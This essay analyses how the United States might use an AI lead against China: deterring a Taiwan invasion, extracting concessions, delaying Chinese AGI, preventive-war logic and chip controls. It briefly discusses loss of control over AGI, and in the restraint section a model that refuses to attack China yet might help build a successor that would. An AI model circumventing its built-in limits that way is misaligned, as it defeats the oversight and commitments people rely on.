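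Parity would not satisfy him either, because he fears that evenly matched powers could divide the world into spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each autocracy using AI to repress its own people. Deterrence might keep the peace between the spheres, but it would not protect people from their own governments.

A government may also gain by not saying exactly what its lead is for. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a precise red line lets an opponent act just short of it, and that leaders dislike rigid commitments because they want flexibility. If Washington doesn't say whether it would respond to a blockade, a cyberattack or a new data centre, Beijing has to be careful about all of them.

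Vagueness works better for threats than for promises. A driver who doesn't know where the speed cameras are may slow down everywhere, but he has no reason to slow down if he expects a fine even when he obeys the limit.

Finally, Washington could pursue the aims one after another. It could arm Taiwan now, withhold chips during the years when AI matters most, and offer China a deal when the American lead is largest. Mueller thinks it is natural to combine denial, punishment and reassurance, because they affect different parts of an opponent's calculation. Some measures, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack, help with one of these without harming the others.

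Beijing can see the later steps of a sequence from the start. If it expects the bargaining to go badly, it has less reason to tolerate the arming and the chip controls that come before it.

### Which aim each objection hits

The critics mostly object to the AI lead as a whole. Matching their objections to separate aims is an interpretation, but it is useful because an objection can defeat the case for one aim and barely weaken the case for another.

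In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either crosses the finish line. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Washington cannot use an AI that nobody controls to deter, compel or prevent anything, so the objection applies to every use of an AGI lead.

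Tegmark's objection does not apply to every military use of AI. He wants countries to go ahead with "tool AI", which is controllable and does specific jobs, and he counts today's military AI as tool AI. Drones that recognise landing craft would presumably qualify. The case for using AI to defend Taiwan therefore largely survives his objection, but the case for seeking leverage by reaching AGI first does not. He proposes that the United States and China each adopt safety standards that would keep AGI off the market until developers can show it is safe, and then press other countries to do the same.

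Amodei answers that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI. One reader replied to Tegmark that the dispute depends on whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than nearly permanent authoritarian rule. That seems right, and strategy can't settle that question. A game model from RAND suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development, although it leaves out much of the real race. This is a reason to expect restraint to be difficult, but it isn't evidence that racing is wise.

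*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, responds to the main argument for a lead, which is that a rival might otherwise gain a decisive advantage. It argues that the same fear supports cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, which would limit a rival's advantage at much lower risk than racing. They also think that winning may bring less than racers expect. This leaves room for deterrence but weakens the case for seeking dominance to dictate terms. Defenders of a lead can fairly answer that cooperation needs enforcement, which Amodei doubts anyone could provide.

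*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that at most one side can win the race, and that it might not be the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* warns that in a winner-takes-all race, more chips and bigger models only bring the crash closer. A strategy that depends on a US lead would leave the country badly placed if it fell behind, particularly if it had spent years telling China what the leading country can do to one that is behind.

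James Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection is mainly relevant to winning concessions. He compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the result. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side that cares more about the outcome can keep bidding, whereas in a wrestling match a stronger opponent could still throw it. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 percent the size of America's, yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to make it give up its nuclear programme.

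If the Communist Party's survival were at stake, Washington would do badly in a contest with Beijing over which side will accept more risk. It might also do badly in a contest over Taiwan, since Beijing may care more about the island than Americans do. That is a good argument for using AI to stop a landing directly, because an effective defence makes the outcome depend less on each side's willingness to take risks.

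Other critics challenge "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's name for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They doubt that even dominance would make others obey. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", but others often defied the United States in the 1990s. American troops left Somalia after a deadly battle in Mogadishu, and Washington could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. An AI lead might be larger than the American lead of the 1990s, as a defender could argue, but the United States was already vastly stronger than Pakistan when it failed to prevent the tests.

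Mazarr would settle for the United States not falling decisively behind. He wants it to keep investing in AI, learn as much as it can about Chinese AI, make its own society harder to harm, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that others don't fear subjugation. This approach would keep deterrence, drop attacks on Chinese AI, and give up most of the hope of dictating terms. It suits a world in which AI improves step by step. If AI improved itself as fast as Amodei fears, staying roughly even might not be possible for long.

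### A promise that expires

Deterrence comes with a promise that the United States will leave China alone if Beijing does not attack Taiwan. Compellence and counterproliferation put that promise in doubt.

A Chinese official might read Amodei's essays as one plan that starts with mutual defence and chip controls and perhaps ends with the rejection of autocracy itself. On that reading, leaving Taiwan alone would only give China's opponents time to grow strong enough for the rest of the plan. In the compliance condition, everything Washington would do regardless of China's behaviour raises *a*, the chance of harm after complying, for every demand at once.

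Some policies are easier than others to combine with a promise of safety to China. A chip embargo lasting a few years would slow China's economy without threatening the state, and Washington could reduce some of the alarm by setting an end date. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades while accepting that neither would invade the other. A promise of safety is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping China permanently weaker, because China would then depend on American goodwill, and it is incompatible with a policy of regime change.

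Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether Washington could make such a promise believable. They define "trampling" as using a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, and restraint as deciding not to do this even when it would be easy. They see two main difficulties. First, the United States' behavior while other countries can constrain it may give Beijing little evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Second, American aims may change, either because a new president wants different things or because power changes what leaders want.

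Governments usually make promises believable by ensuring that they would suffer for breaking them. A president could promise restraint in public, so that breaking the promise would be embarrassing. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant United States would care less about its reputation abroad.

Spending money up front does not help much either. Suppose trampling China would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive American government, and a convincing gesture of goodwill costs 50. That government would gladly pay the 50 to avoid an attack in the meantime, and trample China later. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive government has even more to gain from buying time than a peaceful one does, so Beijing learns little from seeing Washington pay.

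They find more promise in escrow, where the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. The stake might have to be enormous, and governments have little experience with such arrangements. Another idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave, so that the models would refuse to help violate it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would also need to be sure that the United States had no secret models, and a model that refused to attack China might still help design a successor that would agree to.

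Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough, but that several together might reassure a government that is unsure rather than convinced of the worst. They stress that restraint would benefit America itself by making a preventive war less likely. Washington could combine restraint with the other aims only to a limited extent. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximise both protection, which deters, and vulnerability, which reassures, and that sharing technology calms a rival but also strengthens it. A government that wanted to use its lead to win concessions would have to keep some of the options that restraint is supposed to rule out.

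### Why a declining state might attack now

A preventive war is one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how this can happen even when both governments know war is wasteful. Because fighting destroys things, some peaceful division would always leave both sides better off, but no court can enforce it. The rising state would promise generous terms to avoid an attack today, but it will want to break that promise once it is stronger. Both sides would like a guarantee, but they know it would become worthless (Political Violence at a Glance, *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*). The declining state may therefore attack while it still can. "Declining" here means only that its prospects in a war are getting worse, so China could grow richer every year and still be declining.

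A simple version shows how large the decline has to be. Let everything in dispute be worth 1 per year. Let *w* be what the declining state would get per year from a war now, allowing for the chance of losing and the damage, and let *w*′ be the same for a war after power has shifted. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be how much the state values next year compared with this one.

If it fights now, it gets *w* every year, which is worth *w* / (1 − *δ*) in total. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is everything, or 1. From next year on, the rising state has to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is *w*′ a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *δw*′ / (1 − *δ*). Comparing the two and multiplying by (1 − *δ*), the declining state attacks if

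*w* − *δw*′ > 1 − *δ*

Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.45. If *w*′ is 0.42, the left side is 0.072, which is less than 0.1, so the rising state can buy peace. If *w*′ is 0.10, the left side is 0.36, which is more than 0.1. The declining state then attacks, because even if the rising state handed over everything for a year, that would not make up for what the declining state expects to lose.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If *w* falls by 0.03 a year for twelve years, it ends at 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 that led to war. But because each step is small, the rising state can offer enough each year to keep the peace. In Powell's account, wars come from large, rapid shifts.

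The calculation rests on strong assumptions. Each state acts as a single person, both know what is coming, and a war settles the matter for good. Two further assumptions pull in opposite directions:

- The rising state can hand over everything for a year. If it could give up only half, the threshold would drop from 0.1 to 0.05, and even the small decline to 0.42 would lead to war. No American president could offer China half of what the two countries dispute.
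- After the shift, the rising state keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's general condition lets it pass those savings on. The fall to 0.10 then leads to war only if fighting destroys less than about 29 percent of what is at stake.

A nuclear war would destroy far more than that. If *w* starts at 0.1 or less, no decline makes an attack worthwhile at this value of *δ*. Powell's argument therefore applies best to an attack that a government thinks it can keep limited.

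The leading state can be tempted to go to war too. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". If the United States had to outspend China on AI indefinitely to feel safe, a future president might reason the same way.

### What doubt changes

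Nobody knows how AI will affect the balance of power, and uncertainty usually makes an attack less attractive. Patell and Guest write that Beijing may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to trample China.

Suppose Chinese leaders put each of these at 50 percent, given the ones before it, so the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. Suppose also that *w*′ would be 0.10 if all three came true and 0.42 otherwise. The expected value of *w*′ is then 0.38, and the left side of the condition is 0.108, just enough for an attack. If American restraint persuaded Beijing to lower the third probability to 25 percent, the chance of all three would fall to about 6 percent, the left side would be 0.09, and Beijing would wait. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why partial reassurance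 can be worth having even when nobody can offer a guarantee.

A modest chance of disaster can be enough for Beijing to attack. The break-even point in this example is a little under 10 percent, but it rises steeply if war is costly and the rising state shares the savings from peace. If fighting would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, Beijing would have to be at least 72 percent sure of the worst before attacking.

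Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, write that economic shifts large and rapid enough to provoke preventive war are exceedingly rare. This is somewhat reassuring, unless AI is an exception, as Aschenbrenner predicts it will be.

Doubt about a rival's progress is also dangerous, however. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest risk is a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies in effect that speed makes developers cut corners on safety.

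More information would calm Beijing only if it revealed aims that Beijing could accept. Powell describes how Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims, because he wanted more than it was willing to concede. If Washington wanted to end Communist Party rule, being open about that would not prevent a war.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so an invasion would also affect the AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, because the West relies on Taiwan's factories while China has invested heavily in its own.

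Chip controls widen that difference. If Chinese companies could buy all the Taiwanese-made AI chips they wanted, a war that wrecked the factories would hurt them badly. The fewer they can buy, the less such a war would hurt them. A policy meant to delay Chinese AI therefore also gives China less reason to avoid the invasion that Washington is trying to deter.

Chip export controls probably don't much reduce what China would lose by invading Taiwan. China still depends on Taiwanese chips for many other products, and the January rule allows some sales of the H200. China could also lose its foreign trade and most of its amphibious fleet in an invasion. The Chinese Communist Party's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the island's chip industry.

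The relative loss could matter more to leaders who believed that AI would decide which great power became dominant. One estimate gives the United States an 11-fold lead over China in compute if American controls are tightened. If an invasion froze the American stock of chips while China kept doubling its own every year, China would close that gap in about three and a half years. Both assumptions favour China, since the United States has some factories of its own and Chinese chipmakers would lose foreign tools and parts. Even so, the calculation shows why such leaders might be tempted to destroy the foreign factories that supply American AI, since this would sabotage it without an attack on American soil.

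Monteiro and Debs note an argument that trade restrains governments only when they do not fear that their partners will cut them off. Each new export control makes China's access to foreign chips look more temporary, which makes that access a weaker reason to keep the peace. Japan went to war in 1941 after it lost access to the oil it had been buying.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building advanced chip factories outside Taiwan. The West would then lose less if China invaded the island. But Beijing might also think the West had less reason to fight for Taiwan, so Washington would need to strengthen the island's defences at the same time.

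By Powell's reasoning, an approaching AI lead could prompt Beijing to invade sooner only if it expected a decent result from attacking now, a much worse one later, and a quick change between the two. The war games suggest that its prospects are already poor, so it has less to lose by waiting. The danger would be greatest if Chinese commanders were confident of success today but expected AI-guided drones to take away that chance within a year or two.

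There was little sign of such a rush in late 2026. People familiar with US thinking doubted that China would invade before 2028, for reasons unrelated to AI. Taiwan's drones will arrive over several years, so China's prospects will decline gradually. A steady supply of cheap defences is less likely to provoke a rush than a single breakthrough that American officials announce well before anyone can use it.

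### How Beijing reads American aims

Nuclear weapons put a floor under *w*′, because China could still make an attack on itself ruinous however far its other forces fell behind. Amodei says AI might defeat the nuclear deterrent, which could remove that floor. *w*′ might then fall almost to zero in one step, the sort of shift that leads to preventive war. He adds that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense, a fear that a Chinese reader could share.

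Fearon thinks a threatened state will be able to keep its nuclear deterrent, because it has so many ways to protect it. A colleague of his suggests that China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no American ship could hunt them. Russia's reaction to American missile defences supports his view. Fear of losing its deterrent apparently contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Russia built a new weapon rather than going to war, although such an arms race has its own dangers.

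What Chinese leaders believe may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that companies and their leaders shape opinion more than the American government does, and that they have strong reasons to oversell it to attract investment.

The evidence on Chinese beliefs is patchy. In March 2023, five months after the first sweeping American chip controls, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing and suppressing China on every front, but such speeches are also meant to rally people at home. An internal party directive from 2013, known as Document No. 9, is stronger evidence because it was not written for the public. It warned that promoting Western constitutional democracy was an attempt to undermine the party's leadership. Officials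 who already believed this will readily see an "eternal 1991" as a plan to remove them from power.

Chinese military researchers also seem to make little distinction between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on how these writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The Chinese writers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, even though DeepMind was based in London and its program played a board game. An essay by the head of an American AI company may therefore carry more weight in Beijing than its author intends. Mueller raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

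The evidence on timing is less alarming. The Chinese experts in the reports that Mazarr draws on expect a gradual competition. They also think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and that free, open models could win China influence abroad. Together, the evidence suggests a government that expects American hostility but not imminent defeat. That outlook makes concessions unlikely, because Beijing expects the pressure to continue whatever it does, but it does not yet give China much reason to attack. A sudden American breakthrough, or a well-publicized claim of one, could give it more reason.

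### The three aims side by side

In the table, the last column separates delay from prevention, because they need such different means.

| | Deterring an invasion of Taiwan | Extracting concessions | Delaying or preventing Chinese AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Drones, missiles, sensors and secure networks that can stop a landing | Limited, reversible pressure that hurts more than the concession would | Delay: control over chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services. Prevention: the means to find and destroy data centres repeatedly |
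| Size of lead | Modest, if armed forces turn it into weapons in time | Large, and perhaps never enough for demands that threaten the party's rule | Delay: roughly 11 times China's compute for one to two years. Prevention: far more than chip controls can produce |
| Visibility of lead | Beijing must see the forces, though not the models behind them | Beijing must see both the power and its limits | Delay: works unseen. Prevention: each side must be able to follow the other's research |
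| Credibility | Fairly high for denial, lower for punishment | Low where China cares more than the United States does | Delay: needs no threat, but needs allies to keep cooperating. Prevention: low against a nuclear power |
| Assurance | China stays safe if it refrains, and Taiwan does not declare independence | This demand is the last, and the pressure ends | Delay: needed only if Washington wants to trade the controls away. Prevention: a China without AGI remains safe from those who have it |
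| Likely path of escalation | An early attack, then strikes on satellites and networks that draw in the United States | Economic or cyber retaliation, then a contest over who will risk more | Delay: trade retaliation and a push for self-sufficiency. Prevention: sabotage, then missile strikes, then nuclear alerts |
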